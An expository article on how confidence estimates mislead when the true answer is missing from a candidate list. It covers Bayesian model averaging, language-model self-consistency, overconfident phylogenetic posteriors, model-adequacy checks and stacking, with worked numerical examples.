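# Uncertainty estimation when the true answer is not among a model's candidates

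## What confidence means when it is spread over a list of candidates

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates the probability that a prediction is right. A biologist may give one family tree of species a probability of 0.99. A photo app may label a bird "heron, 90%". A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) may answer a question and rate its own answer at 95%. People use these numbers to decide which predictions to check and which to accept unchecked. Anyone who oversees an AI system relies heavily on them, since nobody can check every output by hand.

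Many of the methods compute confidence by comparing the items in a candidate set, which is a list of models, labels, exam options or sampled answers. They score each item and divide 100% of belief among the items in proportion to their scores. This works only if the truth is on the list, a condition called the closed-world assumption, which often goes unstated. When the assumption fails, the shares still add up to 100%, and a wrong candidate can receive nearly all of the belief.

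### Dividing by the sum

The oldest recipe is Bayes' rule. Each candidate begins with a prior probability, the belief in it before the evidence comes in. It also has a likelihood, which is the probability it gave to the evidence that then turned up. Prior times likelihood is the candidate's score. Dividing that score by the sum of the scores on the list gives the posterior probability, the belief in the candidate after the evidence. For a list of statistical models $M_1,\dots,M_K$ and data $y$, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write it as

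$$p(M_k\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(y\mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}.$$

Take three candidates, A, B and C, with equal priors and likelihoods of 0.02, 0.001 and 0.001. The priors cancel, and A receives 0.02/0.022, or 91%. Now make all three likelihoods a thousand times smaller. A still receives 91%. The division keeps the ratios between candidates and throws away how well any of them predicted the evidence. (A small likelihood is not damning by itself, because any long and detailed record is improbable under every hypothesis, including the true one. That is part of why the problem is hard.)

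Image classifiers do the same with a different kind of score. The last layer produces a raw number $z_i$ for each label, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Subtracting 10 from every raw number does not change the shares.

With language models, the list usually comes from sampling. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The share of runs that give the most common answer is a rough measure of confidence. If twelve out of sixteen runs give the same answer, its share is 75%, and any answer that never came up has a share of zero.

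### The factor that goes unreported

An answer picked from a list can be right only if the truth is on the list. So

$$P(\text{right})=P(\text{truth is on the list})\times P(\text{right, given that it is on the list}).$$

Most methods report only the second factor, and most readers mistake it for the left-hand side. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) use this decomposition to explain why image classifiers are overconfident about strange inputs. Suppose an image is unlike anything in the training data. The probability that it belongs to the familiar data might be 0.1, and the probability that it both belongs and has the best-fitting label might be 0.09. A standard classifier outputs 0.09/0.1, or 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to any input.

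*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports figures that give both factors. Ma and Zhang drew 16 answers per question from three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics problems. The right answer was among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. They call this property candidate availability. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, so when the right answer was among the 16, the vote picked it about 89% of the time. Ma and Zhang could compute this because contest problems come with an answer key. In ordinary use there is no key, and the first factor, availability, is harder to know than the second.

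### Adding "something else"

The obvious fix is to add a catch-all candidate meaning "none of the listed ones". Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.1, A, B and C have priors of 0.3 each, and the evidence has a likelihood of 0.2 under the catch-all.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 23% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 1% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 1% |
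| None of these | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 75% |

A's probability drops from 91% to 23%, though A remains twenty times as probable as B. The three listed candidates now have a combined probability of 25%, and A still accounts for 91% of that. Multiplying A's original 91% by the 90% probability that the list had before the evidence would give 82%, which is far too high. Because every listed candidate predicted the evidence poorly, the evidence also lowers the probability that the true answer is on the list.

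But someone had to choose the 0.1 and the 0.2. If the catch-all's likelihood were 0.02, the same as A's, A would get 70%. If it were 0.002, A would get 88%. The evidence doesn't determine which likelihood is correct.

The choice is easier when the missing candidate is specific. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for *Salmonella*. A careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests come back positive, which favors "careless" by more than three million to one if those are the only two hypotheses. Then the inspector wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive regardless of the kitchen. By the same arithmetic, a prior of only 1% would give that explanation a posterior probability of about 98%.

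*Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), discusses a report that Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, where luck alone would give about 7,420. If luck and telepathy are the only candidates, the posterior probability of telepathy is a decimal that begins with more than a hundred nines. Jaynes then adds "deception" to the list, which includes careless records, a hidden mirror, selective reporting and outright fraud. Deception could produce the data just as easily, and Jaynes thought it more probable than telepathy to begin with, so telepathy is no longer nearly certain.

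Unlike specific alternatives such as a contaminated strip or a hidden mirror, a general "something else" makes no predictions. Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017). Leonard Savage held that one can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding a catch-all, though he conceded that the probability of any particular datum under it would be vague. George Barnard asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else", and said that we do not know it. Dennis Lindley thought the worry was a red herring, because a posterior is conditional on nothing new having turned up, and if someone thinks of a new hypothesis tomorrow, it can be added then.

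Lindley's reply is hard to fault as logic, but problems arise when people use the figure. Egon Pearson suggested that one begins by knowing the probabilities are conditional and "when you come to the answer you forget about it". Barnard also objected that a probability of one third computed against one list need not justify the same action as one third computed against another, which matters for anyone comparing confidence figures from two AI systems.

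Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a way to handle the gap. They give the catch-all a positive prior but represent it with a symbol instead of a number. This allows them to calculate ratios between the probabilities of the listed hypotheses, but not absolute probabilities. In a second version, they assign the catch-all no probability and make every other probability conditional on the theories now available. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a project that combines rival theories of consciousness to estimate how probable it is that a given system is conscious, takes an approach close to the second version. The researchers considered reserving some belief for an unknown theory, but did not know what probability to give it or what it would predict. Instead, they warn that their results reflect only the theories they included. This warning is honest, but it leaves the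 reader without a figure for the first factor.

Methods for language models have to assign some probability to the catch-all option, and how they define that option determines whether it can represent the chance that the true answer is not listed. One baseline in *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) prompts a model to spread probabilities over candidate answers, with "None of the above" covering the remaining low-probability ones. This definition assumes that the unlisted answers are improbable.

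*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) computes a posterior over sampled answers and a bucket for unseen ones. For each hypothesis, a matching sample multiplies the score by that sample's confidence, and a non-matching sample multiplies it by a share of the remainder. No sample matches the unseen bucket. If three samples agree, each with confidence 0.8, their answer scores 0.8³ and the bucket 0.2³, which gives the answer a probability of 98.5%. The result would be the same if all three samples repeated the same mistake at that confidence. When all the samples agree, the bucket gains on their answer only if their confidence is below one half. The method's guarantees assume that the true answer is among the candidates. It returns the top candidate even when the true answer is missing, and Aghazadeh and colleagues leave a "no answer" option to future work.

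### True models on and off the list

When the candidates are statistical models, the standard terms come from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994). The M in these terms stands for the list of models.

A problem is M-closed when the true model is on the list of candidates but we don't know which one it is. For example, someone draws a die from a bag of three, knows exactly how each is weighted, and uses the rolls to work out which one they drew.

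A problem is M-complete when the true model is not on the list but can be specified. For example, a commuter could work out the journey time fully from the timetable, the walking distance and the record of delays, but compares two rules of thumb because they are easier to use. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, call the fuller model the "actual belief model". In an M-complete problem, it is the standard for judging the simpler models.

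A problem is M-open when the true model is not on the list and nobody can specify it. One example is a household's shopping over the years. *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size* (Clarke, Clarke and Yu, 2013) also uses the collected works of Shakespeare, treated as a sequence of letters. The sequence had a source, and one can predict the next letter better than by guessing, but no one can write down the mechanism that produced it.

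Authors draw the second boundary in different places. Clarke and colleagues count a problem as M-complete if one can merely imagine that a true model exists, which includes most of science. Yao and colleagues call a problem M-open if nobody can write out the true model. The stricter line seems more useful for oversight, because without an explicit true model one cannot compute how far the list falls short.

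Outside the M-closed case, as Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, summarises Bernardo and Smith's view, assigning probabilities to the models "does not make sense". The formula goes on producing them all the same. Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which combines models in proportion to their posterior probabilities, then has a known destination. With enough data, Yao and colleagues explain, it settles on the single listed model closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far a model's predicted distribution $q$ lies from the true one $p$:

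$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as $q$ gives less probability to things that really happen.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the list holds only "50%" and "80%", with equal priors. Both models are misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters matches the process behind the data. Their divergences from the truth are 0.082 and 0.028. After 200 tosses with 140 heads, the odds favour "80%" by about 50,000 to 1, so a false model has a posterior probability of 99.998%. More tosses would push it higher. Stacking instead picks the weights that predict held-out data best, without estimating which model is true.

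### Three ways for the truth to be missing

Sometimes the true answer is missing because the designer left it off a fixed list. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal has no label for an eleventh, and a multiple-choice question may have no correct option. Running the method longer doesn't help in these cases, because only a longer list or an option to reject every candidate can.

When the candidates are sampled, the right answer may be missing by chance, even though the model can produce it. If each draw has a 5% chance of being right, sixteen independent draws will all miss with probability $0.95^{16}$, or 44%, and sixty-four draws with probability 4%. In that case, drawing more samples helps. Statisticians can also estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen answers.

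The model may also give the right answer almost no probability. If that probability is one in a million, drawing sixty-four answers instead of sixteen makes no practical difference, and an error that many of the samples share will get the most votes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a related problem on hard science questions. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only strengthen the wrong majority, even when the right answer sometimes appears.

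A correct answer can be missing from the samples through bad luck or because the model gives it near-zero probability. There is no sharp line between the two, and where it falls depends on the number of samples. An answer with a 1% chance per draw will usually be absent from sixteen samples and almost certainly present in a thousand. The difference matters because agreement among the samples does not reveal it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in models whose weights stayed fixed. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with open-ended answers, the number of distinct answers also fell to between 43% and 65% of the number without reasoning. A short list of near-identical answers may therefore be correct, or it may be a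 mistake the model makes consistently.

### Testing a confidence figure

Researchers mostly judge confidence figures by calibration and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. AUROC measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration can get worse while AUROC stays the same. For example, halving every confidence figure makes a well-calibrated system underconfident but doesn't change how its answers are ranked.

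The probability that a candidate is correct is the probability that the truth is on the list, multiplied by the probability that the candidate is correct if the truth is on the list. When every test item has the truth on its list, the first factor is always 1, so a good calibration result is evidence only about the second. Suppose a system's 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated on such a test, and the system is then used where the truth is off the list in 30% of cases. If it keeps reporting 90%, it will be right 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9).

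Open-ended questions are a fairer test because the right answer may be absent from the samples. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) sampled a model's answers to quiz questions, merged those with compatible meanings, and presented the results as a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" as an extra option. They then measured the probability that the model gave to the letter of its original answer. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 reached an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.890 when it judged its original answer without the sampled alternatives. Seeing rival answers evidently helps. It is less clear how much "None of the above" helps, because one comparison removed the alternatives and another removed the merging, but neither isolated that option.

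## Evolutionary trees: comparing models that are all wrong

Biologists work out how species are related by comparing their DNA. Each possible family tree is a candidate, and a Bayesian analysis assigns each one a probability. Fourteen species can form more than 300 billion trees, not counting different placements of the root, yet the analysis often gives a single tree a probability close to 100%.

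In the first analysis of this kind, in 1996, Bruce Rannala and Ziheng Yang used 739 DNA positions to calculate a probability of 0.9999 for a tree of five ape species. The tree was biologically reasonable, but the probability looked too high. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) describes a common practice of printing a grouping's probability only when it is below 100%, because most are at 100%.

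Some of these figures must be wrong, because they contradict each other. In *Empirical evaluation of a prior for Bayesian phylogenetic inference*, Yang (2008) analysed 12 mitochondrial genes from 12 baleen whales, a sperm whale and a hippopotamus. The hard part of the tree is how four groups are related: the minke whales, the grey whale, the fin whale with the humpback, and the blue whale with its near relatives. Yang ran the analysis under six substitution models, which are sets of assumptions about how DNA, or the protein it codes for, changes over time.

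| Substitution model | Most probable tree | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| DNA, all changes equally likely | fin + blue, then grey, then minke | 100% |
| DNA, unequal changes, rates vary by position | fin + grey, then blue, then minke | 100% |
| The same, with separate settings within each codon | fin + grey, then blue, then minke | 100% |
| Codons (three-letter units of DNA) | blue + grey, then fin, then minke | 93% |
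| Protein, one rate | fin + blue, then minke, then grey | 72% |
| Protein, rates vary by position | fin + minke, then blue, then grey | 52% |

The six models pick five different trees, and two incompatible trees each get a posterior probability of 100% under different models. Yang also measured support with an approximate form of the bootstrap, which redraws the DNA positions at random, with replacement, and counts how often each tree fits the redrawn data best. Under the most detailed DNA model, the tree with the 100% posterior fit best in only 23% of redraws, and a different tree fit best in 33%. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, later split the same whale DNA in half and compared the results from the two halves and the whole. In many comparisons, especially under the simplest DNA model, the sets of most probable trees had little or no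 overlap.

The list of trees in all of these analyses contains every possible tree, so it includes the true one. But each candidate is a tree plus a substitution model, and no substitution model fully describes how DNA changes. Every candidate is therefore misspecified, and because nobody can write out the true process, the problem is M-open. Biologists hope that the candidate with the true tree will be less wrong than the others.

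### A fair coin and two biased models

Yang and Zhu explain the high probabilities with a much simpler example. A fair coin is tossed, and two candidate models put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The models are equally wrong, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the 0.6 model has likelihood $0.6^h\,0.4^t$ and the 0.4 model has $0.4^h\,0.6^t$. With equal priors, the posterior odds are the ratio of the two:

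$$\frac{P(0.6\mid \text{data})}{P(0.4\mid \text{data})}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{h-t},\qquad \ln(\text{odds})=(h-t)\ln 1.5\approx 0.405\,(h-t).$$

Every head moves the log odds up by 0.405 and every tail moves them down by the same amount. With a fair coin, the log odds follow a random walk with an average position of zero. But the typical size of $h-t$ after $n$ tosses is $\sqrt n$, so the log odds tend to end up further from zero as the number of tosses grows.

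A model reaches a posterior of 95% when the odds in its favor reach 19 to 1, which requires a lead of $\ln 19/\ln 1.5$, or about 7.3. After 10,000 tosses the lead must be even, so both models stay below 95% only if the lead is −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 or 6. The lead has a standard deviation of 100, so each of these seven values has a probability of about $2/\sqrt{2\pi\times 10{,}000}$, or 0.8%, for a total of 5.6%. In the other 94% of cases, one of the two equally wrong models has a posterior above 95%.

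A result of 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails is typical of a fair coin, yet it favours the 0.6 model by about $4\times10^{17}$ to one. Moderate posteriors become rarer with more tosses, because the difference between the number of heads and tails tends to grow, while the range of differences that gives a moderate posterior stays the same. Yang and Zhu calculate that the posterior has a 27% chance of lying between 1% and 99% after a thousand tosses, 9% after ten thousand and 0.9% after a million.

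Huggins and Miller prove more generally that when two misspecified models fit equally well, under mild conditions, the first model's posterior probability ends up near 1 in half of all large datasets and near 0 in the other half. The news article *Bayesian model selection shows extremely polarized behavior when the models are wrong* (2018), about Yang and Zhu's work, compares this to asking a sage whether a grey world is black or white. The sage studies the world and answers "black" with total confidence, then "white" just as confidently the next time.

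The posterior doesn't always behave this way when models tie. Yang and Zhu call its behaviour "good" when it settles on a sensible value such as one half, which happens when the models are identical or overlap where they fit best. They call it "bad" when the posterior varies like a random number from one large dataset to the next. For example, suppose a balance is accurate, but one model gives it a negative bias of unknown size and the other a positive bias. With enough data, both models estimate a bias near zero and make the same predictions, so a high posterior for either does little harm to anyone who looks at the estimates. The coin is "ugly" because its two models still disagree however many times it is tossed. Yang and Zhu argue that real evolutionary trees mostly fall into the "ugly" category too.

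### What more data can and cannot do

An exact tie is unusual. When one model is nearer the truth in KL divergence, the posterior eventually settles on it, as with the coin that landed heads 70% of the time. Huggins and Miller credit this result to the statistician Robert Berk, who published it in 1966. The log odds show why it holds. If the data come from a true distribution $p$, each new observation changes the log odds of model 1 against model 2 by an average of

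$$\mathrm{KL}(p,M_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p,M_1).$$

This drift grows in proportion to $n$, while the random part grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the drift eventually dominates and the better model's posterior goes to 1. The drift depends only on the difference between the two models' divergences. Models with divergences of 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same drift as models with divergences of 5.01 and 5.02, though the second pair is far worse. A posterior of 99.99% therefore doesn't show how far the better model is from the truth, and collecting more data raises the posterior without bringing the model any closer to the truth.

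Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable", because the worse model can receive a high probability by chance before the drift outgrows the random part. In their example the coin is still fair, but the candidates are now 0.42 and 0.6, so 0.42 is less wrong. The log odds drift in favour of 0.42 by 0.0074 per toss. After a thousand tosses they average 7.4, with a standard deviation of 11.5. For the 0.6 model to exceed 99%, the log odds must fall to −4.6, which is 12 below their average, or only about one standard deviation. This happens in 14.8% of datasets of that size. The chance of such a confident mistake stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

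The erratic phase arises when the models err in opposite directions. If the candidates are 0.4 and 0.42, both too low, the less wrong model, 0.42, wins without it.

Yang and Zhu then tested whether simulated DNA behaves like the coin. They generated sequences for four species from a "star tree", on which all four lineages split at the same moment, so none of the three ways of pairing the species is right. Some positions changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed one rate for all. They simulated a thousand datasets at each sequence length. One of the three pairings got over 99% probability in 8% of the datasets with the shortest sequences, rising to 97% of those with the longest.

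In a second simulation, one pairing was correct, but the branch that united the pair was a hundredth of the length of the others.

| DNA positions | Datasets giving a wrong tree over 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

Going from a thousand positions to ten thousand made confident errors four times as common. The whale dataset has 10,605 positions, so biologists do use datasets of a size at which these errors can become more common. Size alone doesn't show that the whale dataset is at high risk, because the risk also depends on the branch lengths and on how wrong the substitution model is.

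Yang and Zhu analysed no new real sequences, so their argument that this effect explains the published probabilities is indirect. A rival explanation is that neighbouring DNA positions change together. Standard models treat positions as independent, so if this happens, the analysis counts the same evidence more than once. Yang and Zhu reply that such dependence should make the problem worse in genes than in the DNA between them, where positions depend on each other less, and that the evidence suggests the opposite. Yang's earlier paper also argues that cutting the effective amount of data to a tenth would not be enough to remove the extreme probabilities, since they already occur in simulations with 200 positions. These replies seem reasonable, but the two explanations could both be true, because ignoring the dependence between positions is another way for every candidate model to be wrong.

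Adding the missing candidate solves the coin problem. With 5,050 heads, even a one-in-a-million prior on "fair" would leave the biased models with almost no posterior probability. Biologists have tried the equivalent for trees, which is to give the star tree some prior probability. But few of them think that several lineages split at the same instant, and the posterior then depends heavily on the prior they choose. Yang tried a different prior on the whale data, which assumes shorter inner branches as the dataset grows. It lowered most of the extreme probabilities. In a smaller analysis of five whale species, however, it changed the probabilities of two trees under the codon model from nearly equal to 5% and 95%.

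### Economics and neuroscience

Overconfident model probabilities also turn up far from biology. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined two well-known analyses. The first compared nine versions of the Smets–Wouters model, which is the usual starting point for the models that central banks use to analyse policy. One version had a posterior of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 bootstrap versions of the economic data and recalculated the probabilities for each. In 35% of them, some version of the model got over 99%, but five different versions took turns at winning. (Smets and Wouters themselves went on to use their base version, which had a posterior of 0.01.)

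The second analysis compared models of how three brain regions influence one another, using brain scans of people listening to speech. The posterior probability that sound enters this network only through one region was 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, a non-negligible share of the resamples gave conclusive support to a different region.

To find the cause, they worked out how much the log odds vary between datasets when two false linear regression models compete. The variation increases when the models' best predictions are far apart, when the models are flexible in ways they don't share, or when they assume less noise than the data contain. How wrong the models are has no direct effect, although very wrong models can differ more from each other.

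In the coin example, moving the two models closer together makes extreme posterior probabilities less likely. If the models assign heads probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, each toss moves the log odds by 0.04 instead of 0.405, and the chance that one model's posterior probability exceeds 95% after 10,000 tosses falls from 94% to about 46%. This counts against the common advice to compare a few very different models that span the range of possibilities. Oelrich and colleagues accept the advice when many intermediate models can be included. With only a few models, the probabilities are likely to be overconfident.

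Huggins and Miller use a resampling method called BayesBag to make the posterior more stable. It computes the posterior on about a hundred bootstrap versions of the data and averages the results. In an example where the better model has a moderate advantage, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about one experiment in 50. The averaged posterior gives the worse model more than 90% in about 7 experiments in 100,000. On the whale data, the sets of probable trees under different substitution models typically overlapped by 30% to 50% with BayesBag, whereas the sets from the ordinary posteriors often had no trees in common. BayesBag requires more computation, and its answers are more cautious when one of the models is true. It also still divides 100% of the probability among the listed models. For the fair coin, the best it can do is split the probability evenly between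 the two candidate values, 0.4 and 0.6.

### Rejecting the whole list

A defender of Bayes' rule can say that the rule worked correctly and that the mistake was leaving the true model out of the candidates. Yang and Zhu take this position seriously, and they point out that statisticians can catch the mistake with a model-adequacy check, which tests whether a single model could plausibly have produced the data, regardless of how well other models fit. The check can reject every candidate, and it doesn't require a prior or likelihood for "something else".

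The usual Bayesian version is posterior predictive checking. The analyst draws parameter values from the fitted model's posterior, uses them to simulate a new dataset of the same size, and computes a summary of it, such as an average. The analyst repeats this many times and compares the simulated summaries with the real one. *Phylogenomic mixture models outperform homogeneous and partitioned models* (2026) counts a model as fitting if the real value is within two standard deviations of the mean of the simulated values.

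The coin models fail the check badly. The 0.6 model predicts 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 49. If the real count is 5,050, the model misses by 19 standard deviations, even though its posterior probability is almost exactly 1. The 0.4 model misses by even more. The check shows how poorly each model fits, which the posteriors don't show because dividing by the sum discards that information.

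The result depends on the summary, though. A coin might land heads 60% of the time but tend to repeat its last result. The 0.6 model, which treats tosses as independent, would correctly predict about 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. But it would also predict about 4,800 switches between heads and tails, far more than the coin would produce. For dated trees, *DiagnoDating* (2026) uses four summaries: the mean, variance and maximum of the branch lengths, and the share of total length in the inner branches. It will miss an error that leaves all four unchanged.

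These checks are also lenient, because they test the model on the same data used to fit it. *Identifying Patterns of Selection at Synonymous Sites in a Pseudomonas Phylogeny* (2026) explains that when a model is adequate, the p-values cluster around 0.5 instead of spreading evenly from 0 to 1. An unremarkable p-value is therefore weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems.

Chen, Kenney and colleagues (2019), in *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models*, built a stricter test. They group DNA positions by the mix of letters found across the species, and compare each group's size with the fitted model's prediction. On 23 real datasets, the test rejected a simple substitution model in most cases and the most complex standard model in many. But it rejected a single-rate model only 31% of the time in simulated sequences of 500 positions where half the positions changed ten times as fast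 as the rest. A similar unmodelled difference in rates produced the false certainty in Yang and Zhu's simulations.

Yang argues that biologists have to use the models that exist. If tests reject most of those models, a rejection doesn't show which conclusions are safe, but it is still a reason not to take a posterior of 100% literally.

An analysis can pass a calibration test even when its model is misspecified. In simulation-based calibration, the analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them, runs the analysis on those data and records how often the posterior intervals contain the drawn values. In *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, King (2026) applied a newer version, which starts from parameter values already fitted to real data, to the tree-dating software BEAST 2. The software passed on both datasets, vocabulary from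 Indo-European languages and horsefly RNA, but posterior predictive simulations showed that the assumptions about how the trees branch were misspecified in both analyses.

The two results are compatible because in a calibration test the model itself generates the simulated data, so the true model is always among the candidates. King concludes that software bugs do not explain earlier dating results, but the test gives no evidence that the dates are right. In the language analysis, King simulated extra data on trees with ages from about 6,000 to 13,000 years, and the estimate was around 8,000 years every time. The analysis still passed the test because its intervals were wide enough to contain the right share of the true ages.

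*When Complex Models Fit the Wrong Mechanistic Complexity in Phylogenomic Analysis* (Liu and Liberles, 2026) discusses simulations by Lozano and colleagues in which every DNA position followed the simplest substitution model but different genes had different family trees. Analysts often join such genes and fit a single tree. In the simulations, standard selection methods then increasingly favoured complex models with rates that vary by position, although the true rates did not vary. The extra parameters absorbed the conflict between the genes. Such a model may pass an adequacy check even though its central assumption, that all the genes share one tree, is false. To detect the problem, Liu and Liberles recommend simulating data under several sets of assumptions, but this requires someone to have already thought of the right alternative.

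## Stacking: combining eight wrong models

Stacking weights, unlike the weights in Bayesian model averaging (BMA), do not measure belief that each listed model is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues published the final version of their argument for stacking in 2018, with comments from other statisticians and a reply. Their simplest example has eight candidate models, all of them wrong.

The data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, written N(3.4, 1). The analyst doesn't know this and considers eight candidates, N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1). Each candidate has a fixed mean and standard deviation, so the analyst only has to choose the weights.

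### How BMA ends up with N(3, 1)

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 is half the squared distance between their means. N(3, 1) is therefore 0.4²/2 = 0.08 nats from the truth, and N(4, 1) is 0.6²/2 = 0.18 nats from it. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The other six candidates are further away.

An observation $y$ adds $3.5-y$ to the log odds of N(3, 1) against N(4, 1), so values below 3.5 favour N(3, 1). The average value is 3.4, so N(3, 1) gains 0.10 nats per observation on average. After 50 observations the average lead is 5 nats, or odds of about 148 to 1. After 200 it is 20 nats, or nearly 500 million to 1.

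As with the coin tosses, the worse model can lead by chance, and N(4, 1) does so in about 24% of datasets after 50 observations. With more data, the BMA prediction becomes N(3, 1) alone, which is centred 0.4 too low.

### The stacking objective

Stacking chooses the weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ that solve

$$\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)\right),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1.$$

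The term $p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$ is the probability density that model $k$ gives to observation $i$ after fitting to all the other observations. Leaving out observation $i$ prevents a flexible model from scoring highly by memorising the data. The inner sum is the density that the weighted mixture gives to the same observation. The logarithm of this density is the score, which falls steeply when the mixture gave little probability to the observed value. The average of these scores estimates how well the mixture will predict new observations from the same source. The constraints on the weights ensure that the mixture is a probability distribution.

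Doing this exactly requires fitting every model $n$ times. Yao and colleagues instead fit each model once and reweight the results to approximate what the model would have predicted without each observation. They use a diagnostic to identify the observations for which this approximation is unreliable, and refit the model without each of those.

The difference from BMA comes down to the order of two operations. For candidates like these eight, with nothing to fit, BMA and stacking start from these two expressions:

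$$\text{BMA: }\ \sum_k w_k\prod_i p(y_i\mid M_k)\qquad\qquad \text{stacking: }\ \prod_i\sum_k w_k\,p(y_i\mid M_k).$$

BMA multiplies each model's densities over the whole dataset before adding them across models, which is correct if one model produced every observation. Small advantages multiply with each observation until one model has nearly all the weight. Stacking takes a weighted average of the models' densities at each observation, so N(4, 1) can keep some weight because it predicts the higher values well, even though N(3, 1) predicts better overall.

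With unlimited data, the best weights in the example are about 62% on N(3, 1), 38% on N(4, 1) and zero on the rest.

| Prediction | Mean | Standard deviation | KL divergence from truth | Chance of a value above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, N(3.4, 1) | 3.40 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.47% |
| BMA, N(3, 1) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.080 | 0.13% |
| Stacking | 3.38 | 1.11 | 0.011 | 0.95% |

Stacking removes about six-sevenths of the divergence, and its mean is almost right. But its predictions are too spread out, and it gives values above 6 twice their true probability. The excess spread is unavoidable because a mixture's variance is the variance within its components plus the variance between their means. Any mixture of these candidates with a mean of 3.4 has a variance of at least 1.24. Bertrand Clarke, one of the commenters, wrote that the stacked prediction converges to the correct distribution, but it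 only comes close because its variance stays too high.

Robert Winkler and three co-authors suggest averaging the candidates' quantiles (the values below which a given share of the distribution lies) instead of their probabilities. Here, this recovers the truth exactly because the candidates differ only in location. The 97.5% quantiles of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) are 4.96 and 5.96. Weighting them 60 to 40 gives 5.36, the 97.5% quantile of N(3.4, 1), and the same works for every other quantile.

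Older versions of stacking scored only the average prediction, so they couldn't distinguish between mixtures with the same mean. In the example, a 60/40 mixture of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) has a mean of 3.4, but so does a mixture with about 66% on N(1, 1) and 34% on N(8, 1). The second mixture has two separate humps and a standard deviation of 3.5.

### Simulations, duplicates and small samples

Yao and colleagues repeated the eight-model experiment 500 times at various sample sizes. Stacking predicted new data better than BMA except when the sample was extremely small.

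They also added extra copies of N(4, 1) to the list while keeping the sample at 15 observations. Stacking's performance was essentially unchanged, because a copy adds no new mixtures, but BMA's got worse. When every entry has the same prior, two copies of a model get twice the prior of one. At 15 observations, N(3, 1) leads N(4, 1) by an average of 1.5 nats, or about 4.5 to 1, so five copies of N(4, 1) would be enough to give the worse prediction more weight. This matters whenever a machine generates the list, since it may produce many near-identical candidates.

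In a harder test, the outcome depended on 15 variables and each of the 15 candidate models used only one of them. Stacking beat six other methods, including BMA and two ways of picking a single best model. Yao and colleagues then made the problem M-closed by having the first candidate use the first variable, the second use the first two, and so on, up to a candidate that used all 15. With large samples, almost every method put its weight on the true model, but BMA did not.

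When the true model is on the list, BMA's failure comes from the priors on each model's parameters. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and the analyst gives it a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the fitted model's predictions, but Yao and colleagues explain that it cuts the model's posterior probability by a factor of about 10 or 100. Stacking scores the predictions after fitting, so it is much less sensitive to the choice of prior.

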